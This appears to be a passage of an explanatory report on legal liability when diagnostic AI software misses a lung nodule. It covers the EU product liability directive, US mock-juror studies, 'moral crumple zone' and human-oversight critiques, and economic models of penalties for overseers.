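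A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts consider factors such as its design, presentation, instructions and foreseeable use. One missed nodule would not normally prove a defect, since nobody can expect software to find every one. The patient would have a better case if the software missed far more nodules behind the heart than its instructions suggested.

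He probably doesn't know how often it misses them, but the manufacturer does. Once he has presented enough evidence to make his claim plausible, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets. This could include test results by nodule position, complaints from other hospitals and usability studies. The company may even have to compile new documents.

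The patient normally has to prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them. But the court must presume a defect if:

- the manufacturer fails to disclose the evidence it was required to disclose;
- the product breaches a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent this kind of harm;
- an obvious malfunction caused the damage.

Once Article 14 of the AI Act applies to medical devices, a patient who showed that the software breached it could ask the court to presume a defect. If Parliament and the Council move medical devices out of the Act's main requirements, patients would lose that argument unless device law contained an equivalent rule.

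A court must also presume the defect, the causal link or both if proving them would be excessively difficult and the patient shows that they are likely. The preamble names innovative medical devices and machine learning as possible sources of such difficulty. The manufacturer can rebut any of these presumptions. In most countries it can also escape liability by proving that scientific knowledge at the time could not have revealed the defect.

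Article 13 is the most important provision for human oversight. If a defect and a third party's mistake together cause the harm, the mistake does not reduce what the manufacturer owes the patient. The manufacturer therefore cannot defend itself against this patient's claim by arguing that a radiologist should have caught the error. It may still be able to recover some of the money from the hospital under national law, but a contract between the manufacturer and the hospital cannot limit the patient's claim.

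### Could an interface that invites over-reliance be a defect?

The directive does not mention automation bias, but its wording leaves room for the argument. Foreseeable use includes misuse that is not unreasonable in the circumstances, and the preamble gives the example of someone who operates machinery without concentrating. A tired radiologist who accepts an AI's "normal" label is doing something quite similar. Under the preamble, a warning also cannot make an otherwise defective product safe, so a manufacturer could not defend itself simply by telling radiologists in the manual not to rely on the label.

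The manufacturer would reply that its users are trained professionals whose job is to check the film, and that any useful advice is persuasive. If persuasiveness were a defect, accurate software would be more defective than poor software, because people have better reason to trust it. This is a good objection to a broad rule against persuasive software, but a weaker one against a specific design choice, such as using a reassuring label when the company knew that a more cautious one led radiologists to miss fewer nodules.

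The patient would still have to show that the label made a difference. The test proposed earlier, which compares how radiologists perform with and without the label, could help him. If they miss 30% of the nodules with the label and 10% without it, the label accounts for about two-thirds of the misses, assuming it never helps anyone find a nodule. A court could reasonably conclude that the label probably caused this miss. If they instead miss 28% without it, the label accounts for only about 7% of the misses. A court may later order a manufacturer to disclose the results of this test, which could discourage some companies from running it. But never having tested for such a well-known problem would also hurt a company in court.

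No court appears to have ruled on this argument, and the new rules have yet to produce any case law.

### Which countries are ready?

Lanphear, Speier and Vandenberghe (2026), writing on a blog for manufacturers' defence lawyers, found in September that only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished adopting the directive and that another twelve countries had drafts. Germany's Bundestag passed its law in October (press release, *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts*, 2026), and the law covers software and AI from 9 December (Nicolas, *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht*, 2026). Austria's government had not put a bill before parliament by 4 December (Januschewsky, *Neue Produkthaftung*, 2026).

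If a country misses the directive's deadline, a patient there generally cannot rely on the directive directly against a private company. The patient can ask the court to interpret existing national law in line with it, or possibly sue the state for the delay.

The directive leaves countries little freedom to differ, but some differences remain. Finland will continue to exclude the defence based on scientific knowledge. Finland and Sweden dropped the word "excessive" from their drafts of the rule on difficulties of proof, which would make the presumption easier for patients to use. Lanphear and colleagues doubt that the directive allows this change.

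### The AI Liability Directive

In 2022 the Commission also proposed an AI Liability Directive to help people bring negligence claims involving AI. It would have let courts order companies and users to disclose evidence about high-risk systems, and sometimes presume that a defendant's fault caused the AI's output. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 as part of its drive to simplify EU law.

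The directive would probably have done little for the man with the nodule. According to its preamble, it did not need to cover harm from a human decision when the AI had only given information or advice, because people could trace such harm to the human in the usual way. That assumes the human decides independently of the advice, which automation bias puts in doubt.

In October 2026, Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for new liability rules, while a leading centre-right member argued that the AI Act already provides a full rulebook (Stanciuc, 2026, *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*). Much of the pressure for new rules comes from recent incidents with AI agents, according to *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026). A new proposal might therefore again pay little attention to clinicians who receive advice from AI.

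### How US jurors judge doctors who use AI

In the US, state law governs most malpractice claims, and juries often decide them. A 2024 federal rule adds a narrower risk by barring healthcare providers that receive federal funds from discriminating through their use of decision-support tools. When the health department proposed the rule, it said providers were not liable for algorithms they had not developed, but could be liable for decisions they made using those algorithms, according to *AI Model Design and Physician Liability* (Luan, Singh and Dai, 2026). The rule is still in force, though the current administration has told agencies to give some discrimination cases of this kind low priority.

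Since few real verdicts involve medical AI, researchers have asked members of the public to act as jurors. In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (2021), Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer gave 2,000 US adults a written case in which a physician's treatment decision harmed a patient. Participants judged physicians who accepted an AI's recommendation of standard care more leniently than those who rejected it. Physicians who rejected a recommendation of unusual care received no similar leniency.

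In *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists*, Bernstein, Sheppard and colleagues (2025) studied a situation closer to the X-ray case. They asked 1,334 participants to judge a radiologist who had missed either a brain bleed or a lung cancer.

| What the AI did | Sided with the patient, brain bleed | Sided with the patient, lung cancer |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged the abnormality | 73% | 79% |
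| Missed it too | 50% | 64% |
| No AI involved | 56% | 65% |

The software's "normal" label would therefore do little to excuse the radiologist who missed the nodule. But a radiologist who dismisses a correct warning is in a much worse legal position than one who misses the same disease unaided, so a cautious radiologist might order a scan for every warning, including the false ones. *Explainability matters* (2025), an analysis of liability in healthcare, similarly finds that following the software's recommendation seems legally safer for the practitioner.

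The participants in both experiments read short descriptions, whereas real jurors would also hear experts and discuss the case. Telling participants the AI's error rates tended to help the radiologist, so a defence lawyer would want the jury to hear how often its warnings are wrong.

### Elish's "moral crumple zone"

*Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), by the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish, is the best-known account of operators who take the blame for a whole system's failure. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Elish argues that the human operator of a highly automated system can similarly absorb the moral and legal blame, which protects the technology and the organisations behind it.

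One of her cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A valve had stuck open, but the light in the control room showed only that the system had sent the signal to close it. The operators misunderstood what was happening and made the accident worse, and early accounts blamed them. Another is Air France flight 447, which crashed in 2009 after ice blocked its speed sensors and the autopilot switched off. The pilots made serious mistakes, but automation had left them with little practice at flying by hand in such conditions.

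*Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) applies the idea to a medical chatbot that recommends an unsafe medicine, where people blame the nurse who was supposed to catch the error rather than the chatbot. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) reports a similar worry about Article 14 from the legal scholar Fink, who warns that the overseer may become a "liability sponge" for failures that no overseer could realistically prevent.

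Whether this describes the radiologist depends on how much control the job gave them. A radiologist who had a minute, a clear image and the earlier films, but never looked at the lungs, deserves much of the blame. One who had ten seconds per film at the end of a night shift is much more like Elish's operators. The signed report looks the same in both cases, so investigators need the rota and the time stamps to tell them apart.

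### Green's case against relying on human oversight

Ben Green, who studies government use of algorithms, turned this kind of worry into a general argument against oversight rules in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He reviewed 41 policies, which variously restrict fully automated decisions, require that people can overrule the algorithm, or demand that their involvement be meaningful. His argument has three main steps:

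1. People cannot reliably do what these policies ask of them. They defer to bad advice, reject good advice, and may add biases of their own.
2. The policies therefore make flawed algorithms seem acceptable, because a human check that does not work gives a false sense of security.
3. When something goes wrong, responsibility falls on the person doing the checking, and the companies and agencies that built and adopted the algorithm escape it.

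Much of the evidence for the first step of Green's argument came from outside medicine, including experiments in which people with little training used risk scores to predict crime. Clinicians have years of training and can examine the patient or the scan themselves. The evidence on them is mixed. They often accept wrong advice, but in the large knee MRI study their review cut the AI's errors by more than half. The claim that people cannot oversee AI is therefore too strong for medicine, though Green is right that nobody should assume their oversight works.

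Human oversight does less to shield flawed medical software from scrutiny in Europe than Green's second step suggests. A notified body must still assess the X-ray software, and the radiologist's involvement does not lower its risk class. Green's criticism applies much better to the US exemption for decision-support software, because that exemption depends on whether clinicians can check the software's reasoning, not whether they do.

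Under the new EU directive, the manufacturer of a defective product cannot use the radiologist's mistake to reduce what it owes the patient. But the patient must first prove the defect, and a claim based on the signed report may still be simpler. Only the radiologist can lose a medical licence over the case. Green's concern therefore remains reasonable even where the law has partly addressed it.

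Green proposes replacing reliance on individual overseers with what he calls institutional oversight. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using one at all and present evidence that any human oversight it plans will work. The public could then review the justification, and the agency could go ahead only with democratic approval.

The evidence requirement makes good sense for hospitals. Each hospital would have to show that its own radiologists catch the X-ray software's errors in the time its rota allows, or rely on a test done under similar conditions. Democratic approval is harder to apply to hospitals, because two hundred of them cannot each hold a public review of every software product, and few members of the public could judge a study of missed nodules. A national health body could review the evidence once, in public and with patients involved, and each hospital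 could then show that its own conditions match those tested.

### "This task cannot be delegated"

The German Medical Association argues that physicians are responsible for the entire process of diagnosis and treatment, so they must be able to oversee all of it, including an AI's recommendations. "This task cannot be delegated, especially not to AI", it writes.

This is partly a claim about professional ethics, which Green's evidence cannot refute. A surgeon remains responsible for an operation even when a colleague makes one of the cuts. But by the association's reasoning, if the radiologist must answer for the report, the manufacturer must make software that can be checked and the hospital must provide enough time to check it. Otherwise, the principle would put the radiologist in the position of the operator Elish describes.

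The principle does not make the doctor solely responsible. The association wants stronger liability for manufacturers and suggests requiring them to buy insurance. Without insurance, a patient who wins a case against a bankrupt software company may receive nothing. The association cites the PIP breast implant scandal, in which a French insurance requirement secured compensation for patients in France but not elsewhere.

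To be responsible for a failure, an overseer must also have had a real choice. *Don't blame me*, the study of drone oversight, points out that restricting what overseers can do may make a system safer but also weakens the case for holding them morally responsible. If the X-ray software automatically sent every doubtful film to a second reader, patients would probably be safer, but it would make less sense to blame the first radiologist for not requesting a second reading.

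### Would penalties make overseers more careful?

In a simple model, they would. *When Thinking Pays Off* (2025) treats checking as effort that a person weighs against its benefits. Let *g* be the reward for a right decision, *b* the penalty for a wrong one and *c* the cost of checking. A rational person then accepts the AI's answer without checking whenever

*P*(human right) − *P*(AI right) ≤ *c* / (*g* + *b*).

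If the burden of checking is 1 unit and *g* and *b* are both 10, a radiologist checks only if it would raise accuracy by more than 5 percentage points. Raising the penalty to 90 lowers that threshold to 1 point. The model assumes that the person knows both accuracies and faces the same penalty for every kind of mistake.

Real penalties are often uneven. Suppose a radiologist thinks there is a 60% chance that the software is wrong. If the penalties for wrongly overruling it and wrongly accepting it are equal, overruling is the better choice. If the penalty for a wrong override is four times as large, because only overrides need a written justification, the radiologist should overrule the software only when at least 80% sure that it is wrong. Penalizing wrong overrides more heavily would therefore lead to more missed errors. The mock-juror results suggest that US radiologists face a similar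 imbalance when they dismiss a warning.

Liability can also backfire in another way, as a model by Luan and colleagues shows. An AI company chooses how accurate to make its product for two groups of patients, and accuracy costs more for the disadvantaged group. A physician then decides when to consult the AI. If the AI is less accurate for the disadvantaged group, the physician is liable for following wrong advice about a patient in that group. As this liability rises, the physician at first uses the AI less for disadvantaged patients, even where it would help them. At higher levels of liability, the company improves the product for these patients and use recovers. The model assumes that physicians know the AI's accuracy for each group, and it leaves out malpractice. It also does not measure how well physicians catch the AI's errors.

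A third model, from Bauer's *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026), concerns penalties in contracts when customers cannot see whether a firm's human experts could still catch the AI's mistakes. Suppose a hospital sends its films to a remote reading company that uses AI. The company could show confidence in its radiologists by promising to pay a fixed sum for each serious miss.

That sum has to exceed the loss, because the hospital cannot prove every miss. Bauer assumes that 78% of errors in remote radiology are provable, and fewer if the checker uses the same underlying AI model as the original reading. If that overlap cuts the figure by 40%, the hospital can prove only about 47% of them. The promised payment for a loss of €100,000 would then have to be about €214,000. But many courts refuse to enforce contract penalties far above the actual loss.

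Bauer's main result is that courts and companies can get stuck with penalties so small that they undermine oversight. If courts enforce only ordinary compensation, companies with capable radiologists can't distinguish themselves by promising a larger penalty, so customers have no reason to pay them extra. Courts then see no skill worth protecting with a larger penalty and continue to enforce only compensation. In Bauer's model, the penalties fall on the company, not on the individual radiologist.

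The result depends on three assumptions:

- A court enforces the full promised sum if it accepts that keeping human experts able to step in is a legitimate interest, and otherwise awards only compensation.
- It accepts that interest only if such promises would actually distinguish capable companies from the rest.
- Cases differ in how easily a customer can prove an error and how much the AI systems' errors overlap.

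A computer has checked the core of the proof, so the weak point is the assumptions. Bauer, who runs a compliance firm, acknowledges that no decided case supports the second assumption, and that a court could invalidate the argument in its own country by ruling that the interest is not legitimate.
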